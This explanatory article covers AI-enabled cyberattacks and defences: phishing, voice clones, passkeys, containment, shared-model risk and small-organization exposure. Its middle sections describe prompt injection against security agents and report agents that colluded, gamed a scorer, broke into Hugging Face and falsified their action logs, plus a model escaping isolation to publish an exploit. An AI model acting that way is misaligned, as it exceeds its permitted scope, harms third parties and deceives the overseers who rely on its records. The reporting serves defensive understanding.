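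AI can also screen emails before employees read them. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each email was, it caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. Even at 1%, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have 100 of them flagged. Refusals by the model that writes the email offer less protection, because a good phishing email can be identical to a legitimate one except for the sender's intentions. Most models declined to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" got around most of these refusals.

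### Cloned voices and long conversations

People can't reliably tell a real voice from an AI clone. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two real people with similar voices.

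Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to serve as a defense. An employee who judged like these listeners would suspect about a third of the genuine calls from the boss. If one in 1,000 calls that seemed to come from the boss were a clone, only about one in 540 of the calls the employee suspected would be fake.

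A smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), played openings of scam calls to 22 listeners, who did worse than chance. The synthetic voices it used were not copies of particular people. Nobody in either study had to answer a caller pressing for money, so neither measures how often voice fraud succeeds. Pressure could make people worse at noticing a fake, but a strange request could also alert someone whom the voice alone would have convinced.

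Companies' own tests suggest that phones are a weak spot. The median success rate of simulated attacks was 40% higher by voice or text message than by email, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary*. That is a relative difference based on 35 campaigns, and Verizon doesn't attribute it to AI.

The most worrying result is that an AI gained more trust than human operators over a week of chatting. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend someone by text for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Its 22 participants chatted for seven days with two partners, one of them an AI, and believed both were human. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests, compared with 18% of the human operators' requests. Three widely used safety filters detected none of the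 romance-baiting conversations, which look like ordinary friendliness.

The trial is small, and none of its requests were for people's savings. But Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. If AI can do that work, the number of workers no longer limits the number of victims. This evidence supports Tyagi's worry about mass attacks better than the email trials do. However, the victims are mostly private individuals, whom neither Daybreak nor a company's security team protects.

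### Whether blaming users hides bad design

Anne Adams and Angela Sasse objected to blaming people for security failures long before AI could write an email. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), based on a questionnaire and interviews about passwords, they found that employees often broke the rules because the rules were unworkable. People who had to remember many passwords and change them often wrote them down. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

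1. People mostly break security rules when the rules get in the way of their work or ask too much of their memory.
2. The organization chooses the rules and the work.
3. Blaming the employee therefore leaves the cause of the failure in place.

Later research on phishing supports the first step. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which 37.3% of recipients clicked on an email containing a threat about course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions. The students came from the same population, so the situation explains the difference better than carelessness does. In another study, of about 62,000 employees at a British public body, emails that invoked authority or urgency got more clicks, and authority had the stronger effect. Staff are used to doing what managers ask, so they are doing their jobs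 when they answer such an email quickly.

Francia and colleagues likewise reject the phrase "the weakest link", pointing to workload, time pressure, workplace norms and imperfect defenses. Verizon gives the example of help desks, where employees are hired to help callers but also have to refuse a caller who is lying. Training in how to spot suspicious emails doesn't prepare them to do that.

Even a well-rested employee with a sensible workload may still believe a good fake. The objection matters because it changes the remedy. In Varian's model, telling people to try harder does nothing unless it makes care easier or more rewarding, whereas a better design can make care easier. For example, a company can require staff to confirm any new bank account by calling a number already on file. The call takes two minutes and works however good the cloned voice is, but the rule fails if a manager can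 waive it in a hurry.

### Logins that a fake site can't use

Passwords are the clearest case of a design that asks too much of people. A password works for anyone who types it, so its owner has to recognize every fake site. Passkeys and hardware security keys remove that task by tying the login to a device and a site:

1. When someone sets up the account, their device creates two linked keys. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays secret.
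2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser tells the device which site has asked. If the device has a private key for that site, it signs the number together with the site's address.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site can copy a bank's page perfectly and even pass along the bank's random number. But its address is different, so the device finds no matching key and signs nothing, even if the user doesn't notice the difference. A six-digit code sent by text message is much weaker, because a victim can type it into the fake site and the attacker can use it on the real one seconds later.

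This defeats most password phishing, but it doesn't stop an attacker from stealing a session after the login, as the Hacktron researchers did with OpenAI accounts. Many services also keep a password as a backup, and an attacker who claims to have lost a phone may persuade the help desk to register a new one. An employee can still install malicious software, or log in to the real site and pay a false invoice.

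Many organizations don't even have weaker protection. In one set of cloud accounts that Verizon examined, 37% of organizations had an administrator account that a password alone could open because multifactor authentication was switched off. Better login security would probably prevent more deception at these organizations than more training would, and it doesn't require AI.

### Tyagi's continuous trust validation

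Tyagi himself offered a more general remedy, telling NDTV that security can no longer rely only on behavior analysis and must move toward "continuous trust validation". NDTV doesn't define the phrase, but it resembles what the industry calls *zero trust*, in which a system checks each request instead of trusting everyone who has logged in.

The case for it depends on AI imitating normal behavior well enough to escape monitoring. The trials above show that AI can fool people, which is a different skill. Monitoring software tracks logins, file access and payments. An intruder who writes exactly like the boss still has to either do something the boss doesn't, such as copying the whole customer database, or work slowly enough to blend in, which gives up the advantage of machine speed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time and was hardly better at it than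 its predecessor. Behavior analysis is imperfect, but these results don't show that it has stopped working.

Whether continuous validation would do better depends on what the system checks. Requiring a signature from the employee's security key before each sensitive action can stop someone who has stolen a password or a session. A system that checks typing rhythm, location and working hours is still doing behavior analysis, so an imitator could defeat it in the same way.

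Neither version helps with the deceived accountant. She passes every identity check because she is who she claims to be, using her own laptop and her own key. The useful clue is her behavior, since she is sending an unusual amount to a new account. Continuous validation therefore makes more sense as an addition to behavior analysis than as a replacement for it, and Tyagi's word "only" suggests he may agree.

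Frequent checks also interrupt legitimate work. If 1,000 employees each make 200 requests a day and the system wrongly challenges 0.1% of them, it causes 200 needless interruptions a day across the company. People who see many such prompts may start approving them without reading them, which is the kind of failure Adams and Sasse described.

### What an intruder can reach

Because each of these defenses will sometimes fail, Merritt, the Aviatrix chief executive, wanted companies to limit the damage in advance. His remarks to CyberScoop amount to this argument:

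1. Attackers will sometimes take over an identity, meaning an account that a person or a program uses.
2. The damage depends on how far that identity can move before anyone notices.
3. Patching tools don't decide what an identity can reach, but containment does.

He concluded that containment determines the damage from a breach, and that the speed of finding flaws doesn't.

A 2025 campaign supports the first two steps. Attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. A token lets one program act for another without a password. According to public accounts that Verizon cites, the attackers used these tokens to copy customer data from Salesforce. A company could have lost data this way even if it had fixed every flaw in its own code, but it would have lost less if it had given the add-on access to fewer records.

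The third step goes too far. Intruders often use flaws inside a network to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, so fixing those flaws limits what they can reach from an ordinary account. Beyond patching, CyberScoop lists malware analysis and detection engineering (writing rules for spotting intruders) among the uses of Daybreak's middle tier. Faster detection would shorten the period Merritt describes as "before anyone knows".

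Atkinson's point about attack paths is harder to answer. Suppose a help desk account can reset an administrator's password, the administrator can log in to the backup server, and the server holds a copy of the payroll. Every permission has a sensible purpose and no program contains a mistake, so a tool that looks for errors in code would find nothing to fix. Yet anyone who deceives one help desk worker could reach the payroll in three steps.

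Atkinson told CyberScoop that AI speeds up parts of an attack without changing this underlying problem. The paths are the same, but attackers will find more of them with AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for crossing AISI's hardened test network was $168, so it may now be worth searching for paths that no human intruder would have spent weeks looking for. Defenders could use the same models to map the paths first, and they can start with a full list of accounts and permissions.

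Removing the paths is slow. Verizon tracked weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud systems of companies' suppliers and found that fixing half of them took almost eight months, compared with a median of 43 days for patching a known exploited flaw. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that containment takes longer than patching. A modern cloud service has so many permissions that administrators often can't tell which ones an employee needs, and if they remove too many, people can't work.

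In May, the IMF counted controls that limit an attack's spread among the most effective tools against AI-enabled attacks, though it acknowledged that they are often costly and complex. It argued that they can keep a local break-in from disrupting the whole financial system, but its main concern was attacks on many institutions at once through shared software. It wanted such controls and rapid recovery alongside prevention. The IMF's post also says that "temporary containment" can't replace durable defenses, but this seems to refer to limiting access to powerful AI models rather than limiting an attack's spread.

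Prevention and containment work better together than alone. Suppose 100 break-ins a year cost $1 million each, and 31 of them begin with an exploited flaw, the share in Verizon's data.

| Measure | Yearly damage |
|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million |
| Fixing every flaw that attackers would have used to get in | $69 million |
| Containment that halves the damage from each break-in | $50 million |
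| Both | $34.5 million |

The second row overstates how much damage Daybreak would prevent, since no tool finds every flaw and some of the attackers it blocks would try phishing instead. If half of the blocked attackers switched to phishing and succeeded, the damage would be $84.5 million. Merritt gave no figure for how much containment saves, so the third row uses an assumed one that favors Merritt's argument.

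His argument is a good reply to Altman's promise that companies could use AI to "continuously secure themselves", because fixing code doesn't stop employees from being deceived or remove excessive permissions. But it doesn't show that Daybreak does its own work badly. It is a reason not to buy Daybreak only if the money would do more good elsewhere, which depends on the buyer. A hospital that buys nearly all its software can't repair most of the code, but it can decide what each account can access. A browser maker can't control what an intruder reaches on its customers' networks, so it can best protect them by fixing the browser.

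## Defensive AI as a target, a hazard and a shared dependency

A company that limits what each account can access also has to decide what its security AI can access. An agent needs access to code to repair it, and to live machines to cut off an intruder. Tyagi, the co-founder of Safe Security, told NDTV that if attackers manipulate the defensive AI, "you have effectively weaponised your own security infrastructure ...". Attackers gain more by misdirecting an agent that is skilled at changing code and controlling machines, so making the tool better at its job doesn't remove this danger.

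### How attackers can mislead a security agent

Tyagi's warning assumes that attackers can influence what the AI reads, that this input can change the AI's behavior, and that the AI's owner has given it powers the attackers lack.

Security tools can hardly avoid reading what attackers write. Some analyze malware samples and phishing emails, and others check open-source code, which includes contributions from strangers.

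A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it has to examine as text, and it can't always tell them apart. For example, a stranger whose code is being reviewed by an agent might write in a comment that the security team has already approved it. A human reviewer would probably find that suspicious, but a model might accept the comment and move on. It might also follow an order in the code as if its owner had given it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

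Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* reports on a large 2025 test of this weakness, which offered $170,000 in rewards for breaking the security of dozens of AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. Some gave the attacker unauthorized data, and others triggered illicit financial actions. Even the most resistant model failed in 1.5% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

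Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one trick will probably resist similar ones. But an attacker who finds a trick that works may be able to reuse it on every company that uses the same model. The models in the test are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist better. The test also covered AI agents in general, not security products.

How much an attacker gains depends on the agent's permissions, which the owner controls. If the agent can only write reports, the attacker can get it to overlook a flaw. If it can approve changes to the code, the attacker can get a flaw into the finished product. An agent with administrator access to other machines might give the attacker access to those too.

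### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance published its first findings on 3 November. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) give the order of events:

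- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned his role and who his colleagues were.
- In September, attackers posing as executives of another company interviewed a second engineer for a job. He downloaded a coding assignment that infected his work computer.
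- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the first engineer's computer and a third engineer's. On one of them they found permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that began the theft.

Binance's statement lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. That phrase could cover different failures. The attackers may have misled the tool with planted text, which is what Tyagi feared. They may have exploited a flaw in its software, as ITPro's wording suggests, and a scanner such as Daybreak might have found that flaw beforehand. Or they may have used the tool with the second engineer's login,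 in which case it worked as designed but had too much access.

The theft is good evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder get from one employee's computer to others. But it isn't a confirmed case of attackers turning a defensive AI against its owner, partly because the press accounts don't describe the tool as a security tool.

ITPro and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported that the attackers used the tool to take over the two engineers' wallets, which would mean the AI brought them much closer to the money. The Block and Khaleej Times say it was the engineers' computers. The computer version fits the timeline better, since the attackers still needed stolen credentials and nine more days.

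Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thought only the AI tool was new. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. "It is that the victim did." The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which needed an AI model. Segal's firm sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but this point does little to promote his product.

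His account fits the published facts, though it doesn't show that the AI tool was essential. A group that spent months on this attack might have found another route to the engineers' computers. The tool undid part of Binance's earlier response, because it let the attackers compromise the engineer whose computer and credentials Binance had replaced in June.

Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, according to The National. It also expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behavior. Adding more AI after such an attack can make sense, because software that only raises alerts gives an intruder much less to exploit than a tool that can reach engineers' computers.

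### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent can also do damage without an attacker misleading it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports an investigation on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

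OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw couldn't be exploited, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that started on 11 July.

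The agents broke into another company's systems mainly, it seems, to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI hadn't built it to do.

Agents joined the attack even though their recorded reasoning included statements that it was outside their assigned tasks. This matters for any company that relies on written instructions to limit what a security agent does. The 700 were a small fraction of all the agents in the test, but more than half of those that used the message board. An agent that rarely goes beyond its assigned tasks when working alone may do so more often when it works with others.

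Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, so many that they left much of the work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they flag. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

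Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agent two days later, according to The Indian Express. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, it said that neither this model nor any other it planned to release soon was involved.

That is only partly reassuring for Daybreak's customers. The test runs included an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that Daybreak Blue offers and that OpenAI used to build GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol may not have taken part in the attack, but even that wouldn't show that it is safe in general. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse.

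Other evidence suggests that the behavior isn't unique to this test. In a June report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The IMF's June note describes an earlier incident in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped from an isolated test environment, emailed a researcher and, without being told to, published details of an exploit on public websites. If a company used such a model to find flaws in its own products and the model published them, the company could lose the time it needs to fix them.

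Impossible tasks also arise in ordinary security work. A customer may ask an agent to prove that a flaw is exploitable when it isn't, or to break into an application that has no way in. The agent should report failure, but it may instead attack the server of a supplier that never agreed to the test.

### Permissions, isolation and review

In the August post, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers who use Codex to switch from "full-access" mode to "auto-review", which checks any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. OpenAI also promised better monitoring and said it was prioritizing alignment training and testing for upcoming Daybreak releases. But it left auto-review optional, though it requires hardware security keys for individual accounts. Those keys do not stop an agent from overstepping while its owner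 is logged in.

OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. The Hugging Face incident suggests that enforcement is the more important of the two, since the agents there carried out an attack they had identified as out of scope. Binance's experience also supports narrow permissions, because the attackers relied on an engineer's permission to deploy containers. This evidence comes from hindsight, though, and nobody has tested the same attack against Binance with tighter permissions.

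Narrow permissions also make a tool less useful, because an agent that can't touch live machines can't disconnect an infected one. The World Economic Forum's May paper suggests giving agents more freedom when an action is low-risk and reversible. For example, an agent might block a suspicious internet address by itself, and an administrator could unblock it if it belongs to a trusted partner. The rule is sensible, but an attacker could still try to trick the agent into blocking the partner, who would stay cut off until somebody noticed.

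OpenAI recommends isolating security agents from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and regularly testing whether the barriers hold. Its own barriers failed in July, and Anthropic's failed with Mythos. Most customers have less experience with these models than the labs do. The two failures justify regular testing, but we can't estimate from them how often isolation works, because barriers that hold rarely make the news. Some work is also hard to isolate. Daybreak Blue, for example, supports incident response, which usually requires current data from the systems under attack.

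Segal says people, too, should open unvetted code only in isolation, on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer they can delete afterwards), which he says "removes the entire attack". This would probably have contained the infected coding assignment, but these attackers had already failed once in June and returned with a different approach.

The evidence for reviewing risky actions is somewhat better. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior. It also found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so a monitor can probably spot trouble in their reasoning. But the systems varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool them. In about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified the record of its own actions. All the falsification they saw was small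 in scale, but a reviewer still needs a record that the agent can't alter.

Suppose an attacker misleads an agent in 1.5% of attempts. If a reviewer independently stops 90% of the resulting harmful actions, the attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 78% to 14%. The benefit could be much smaller if the reviewer is another copy of the same model and reads the same planted text, because the text may mislead both.

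### When many firms rely on the same models

Two copies of a model that make the same mistake are a small example of what Tyagi called a "systemic cognitive monoculture". In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a large area, so one disease can destroy all of it. Banks, governments and companies increasingly rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers, and Tyagi feared "that everybody fails in the same way at the same time".

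The IMF's June note, which gives its authors' views and not necessarily the Fund's, describes a related danger. It warns about flaws in shared software and about shared suppliers, because one supplier's failure can disrupt all its customers. It also mentions widely used models as a source of common failure, but it is mostly about software and suppliers, whereas Tyagi was concerned with the models' judgment.

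In a simple example of what sharing a tool changes, ten firms use the same software, and each runs a scanner that misses a given flaw one time in ten. The firms either use ten scanners whose mistakes are unrelated or share one scanner, which gives them all the same result.

| | Ten unrelated scanners | One shared scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that miss the flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm misses it | 65% | 10% |
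| Chance that all ten miss it | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The average firm is equally safe whether the ten firms share one scanner or use different ones. An attacker who needs to break into any one firm does better when the scanners differ, but an attacker who wants to disrupt all ten does far better when the firms share a scanner. Sharing is worse if ten simultaneous failures do more harm than ten separate ones, which is likely in banking. Customers of one failed bank can still be paid through others, but if ten fail at once, payments may stop altogether.

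The case for different scanners is even stronger if the firms tell the software's maker what they find, because one discovery can then protect everyone. At least one of ten unrelated scanners will almost certainly find a given flaw, whereas a shared scanner will miss it one time in ten.

Real scanners fall somewhere between these extremes, because different models learn from similar material and miss some of the same flaws. Suppose half of each scanner's misses are flaws that every scanner misses. Using two scanners instead of one then lowers the chance of overlooking a flaw from 10% to about 5.3%. Using ten lowers it only to 5%, because the shared misses remain, so the second scanner provides nearly all the benefit.

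In HoF-Bench, spreading scans across different models uncovered more flaws, which supports using several tools. But the test didn't measure whether a mix of tools prevents many companies from failing at once. Each extra tool produces reports that somebody has to check and gives attackers another agent to mislead.

A bank that buys security products from two vendors might get the same model in both, because security companies such as SpecterOps can pass OpenAI's models on to their own customers.

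A different model can also help when a supplier fails. Anthropic switched off two models in June, and their users lost access even though nobody had attacked the company and the models had made no mistake. A company with a second supplier could have carried on, provided that supplier didn't depend on Anthropic. The IMF paper calls on regulators to find out which suppliers the financial system depends on most and how easily firms could replace them. It says oversight of these dependencies is at an early stage, with few standard ways to measure them.

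### Over-reliance and lost skills

The World Economic Forum's paper warns that heavy reliance on AI creates a false sense of security and gradually erodes the expertise needed to step in when systems fail. Employees get less hands-on practice when software does the routine work.

Some of the paper's successes show how this could happen. Accenture's faster website checks free engineers for more complex work, but routine checks may be how junior staff learn to recognize a badly configured site. In the same paper, 54% of organizations name a shortage of skilled people as the main barrier to using AI in security. If they use AI to make up for that shortage and so train fewer people, they may find it harder to supervise the tools later.

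How quickly this happens probably depends on the skill. An engineer who has used a scanner for a year can likely still read code, but someone who has never investigated an intrusion without AI may not know where to start. The damage could also stay hidden for a long time, because a team's results may keep improving until the tool stops working.

The paper recommends combining AI with human judgment, simulating AI failures and designing systems that keep security operations running during an outage. A bank could switch off its AI tools for a morning and see whether its staff can still find and isolate an infected machine. A harder exercise would leave the tools running but feed them false information, because a misled agent may be harder to notice than an outage.

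## Organizations that cannot use the tools

A small-town water utility with one part-time computer technician has no AI security tools. If attackers get AI and the utility doesn't, AI could make the utility less safe even while it makes Microsoft or a large bank safer, so whether AI favors defenders would depend on the organization.

### The argument about late adopters

Benjamin Murphy of Harvard Law School and the independent researcher Twm Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI will have this effect. They use "trailing-edge" for organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching. Their argument runs as follows:

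1. Trailing-edge organizations defend themselves poorly.
2. Most have escaped serious harm because skilled attackers are scarce and small targets aren't worth their time.
3. AI makes attacks cheaper, lets less skilled people carry them out and makes the culprits harder to identify, so more of these organizations become worth attacking.
4. AI also shortens the time between a published fix and a working exploit, so catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough.
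5. These organizations will adopt AI defenses late, because they lack the money and staff to fit new tools to old systems.

They conclude that attacks on trailing-edge organizations will rise sharply, even if AI also brings large benefits to defenders who can use it.

The evidence for the first step is good. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures from 2025, when only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. The second step is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the attacks that criminals decided against.

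Their main example for the fifth step is Equifax, the American credit agency that lost records on about 148 million people in 2017. Years earlier, auditors had found eight problems with its patching and recommended automated tools and a full inventory of its systems. Equifax didn't act on this in time. When a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications, became public in March 2017, its staff patched the systems they knew about but missed an old one. Attackers got in through that system in May, and Equifax noticed at the end of July.

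AI probably could have found the forgotten system, as Murphy and Stone think, but Equifax already knew that it needed an inventory and hadn't made one. Equifax was also a large company with a security department, so small organizations aren't the only ones on the trailing edge.

### A target worth $2,000

Suppose hacking a dental practice would earn a criminal $2,000 but take $10,000 worth of skilled labor. Even a successful attack would lose $8,000, so criminals leave the practice alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes a profit of $1,500.

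Real attacks often fail. The expected profit is the chance of success times $2,000, minus the cost of the attack.

| Chance of success | Expected profit if an attack costs $10,000 | Expected profit if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$8,000 | $1,500 |
| 50% | −$9,000 | $500 |
| 25% | −$9,500 | $0 |
| 10% | −$9,800 | −$300 |

The practice was safe from this criminal at the old price even with no defenses, but at the new price it is safe only if its defenses keep the criminal's chance of success below 25%. Automatic updates and a second login factor might be enough to do that without a frontier model.

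The $500 figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically crossed AISI's hardened test network for less. Criminals would still have to get a model that capable without its safeguards.

The example also leaves out the attacker's other options. A criminal who can run only 100 attacks a month will choose the 100 most profitable targets, and a company worth $50,000 to the criminal is a better target than the dental practice, however little an attack costs. Cheaper attacks therefore endanger the practice only if criminals can also run many more of them, which AI probably makes possible.

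Victims can lose far more than attackers gain. The 2017 WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have protected them. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom.

Spending little on security may have been reasonable until now. If a break-in would cost the dental practice $20,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $200, and a $3,000 defense isn't worth buying even if it works perfectly. If the chance rises to 25%, the expected loss is $5,000 and the defense is worth buying. But a practice that waits until attacks are common may not find anyone to help, because many others will be looking for the same specialists. The calculation also leaves out the harm to patients whose records the thieves sell.

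Being an unprofitable target for criminals doesn't protect a utility from a government that wants to cause disruption. In the summer of 2026, hackers disrupted equipment at American water utilities, and Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) links the attacks to Iranian state-backed groups. By 30 July the FBI had reports from 27 providers in at least seven states. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) puts the number of breached water utilities at more than 100. Neither report attributes the attacks to AI, so this is evidence that small utilities are exposed, but not that AI has made them more so.

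### Who uses AI in security

In the World Economic Forum's May paper, 77% of organizations reported using AI in security. Governments, NGOs and smaller organizations lagged because they had less money, fewer skilled people and less usable data.

The 77% includes some fairly light use. The paper reports that 52% of organizations use AI to detect phishing and 46% to detect intrusions and other anomalies. Many of these organizations may only have bought an email filter with AI in it, which takes much less skill than supervising an agent that repairs code.

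A shortage of skilled people may be harder to solve than a shortage of software. In a World Economic Forum (2026) survey published in January, 46% of small organizations said they lacked cybersecurity expertise, compared with 29% of large ones. The share was 57% in the public sector and 51% among NGOs. The organizations assessed themselves, and a small firm that has never looked for intruders may not know what expertise it lacks.

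The IMF warned in May that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because they have fewer resources and attackers may choose regions with weaker defenses. Attackers did serious damage to such countries before these AI models existed. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that ransomware led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022.

In its June note, the IMF described a "global security divide". Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software as banks elsewhere, but they have fewer staff to defend it and less access to frontier tools. They may also be late to install suppliers' fixes. The IMF says AI is less effective against bespoke systems, which these banks often use, but it also warns that AI can find and exploit flaws in specialized code that few human attackers could read. If so, unusual software will protect a bank less as models improve. The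 IMF gives no figures for how much more often attackers succeed in poorer countries, so its warning about a divide is a reasonable inference, not a measured effect.

### What small organizations gain from their suppliers

A small organization can benefit from AI without using it directly. The dental practice probably uses Windows, a common browser and an online booking service. If Microsoft uses AI to find and fix a flaw in Windows, the practice gets the fix without hiring anyone. Murphy and Stone accept this. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws without taking longer to fix them, which supports the point. Smaller suppliers may benefit too, since some outside researchers have moved to other firms' code.

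This help is most reliable for online services, where the supplier repairs its own servers and the customer has nothing to install. It doesn't reach every weakness:

- **Custom code.** If a contractor wrote a town's billing program and nobody else uses it, no supplier is searching it for flaws.
- **Bad settings.** Microsoft can repair Windows, but it can't know whether a customer meant to let every employee open the payroll.
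- **Uninstalled updates.** A fix does nothing for a computer that nobody has updated.
- **Slow or vanished suppliers.** After the Heartbleed bug, some owners of industrial equipment waited weeks for a fix, and others never got one because the maker had gone out of business.

Updates that an organization hasn't installed are the main way AI could leave it worse off than before, not just further behind, because each patch can show attackers the flaw it fixes. An organization that was one Microsoft release behind in October lacked more than eight times as many fixes as one that was a release behind in April. Attackers will never use most of those flaws, but the October release gave them many more to choose from. If attackers wouldn't have found the flaws on their own, Microsoft's search for them put customers who update slowly at greater risk, while making those who update promptly safer.

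### What OpenAI offered, and the August letter

OpenAI acknowledged in its April plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run frontier models themselves. It proposed to reach them through companies that manage security for others, industry bodies, large security vendors and programs supported by CISA. This is a sensible way to address the shortage of experts, because one skilled team can look after hundreds of clients. But each client still has to let the provider change its systems and, unless someone subsidizes the service, pay for it.

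On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter signed by more than 100 organizations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) describes the signatories as technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (2026) adds IBM, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the signatories later numbered more than 150 and included Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into the month before.

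OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". It asks different things of four groups.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organization | Treat security as urgently as an attack in progress, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, and use cheaper models for broad checks and frontier models for the hardest problems |
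| Security companies and technology partners | Give operators of critical infrastructure AI defenses they can use, with hands-on help, and measure how many organizations are protected |
| Governments | Fund defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and speed up trusted-access programs |
| AI labs | Provide access, significant funding, training and hands-on support |

The prediction has been right so far, at least about the number of attacks. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The letter's requests for funding and hands-on help also address what small organizations lack. But the signatories attached no money or deadlines to the letter, as eSecurity Planet points out, and many of them sell the products it recommends. The letter's first request is also unrealistic for a utility with one technician. Robbie Mueller of the security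 company ArmorCode told eSecurity Planet that organizations can fix only about one in ten of their open flaws each month.

A week later, one signatory, OpenAI, committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It said it wanted organizations to use the subsidized access within six months. The program starts in the United States and gives priority to water and electricity providers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system staff and help them with repairs.

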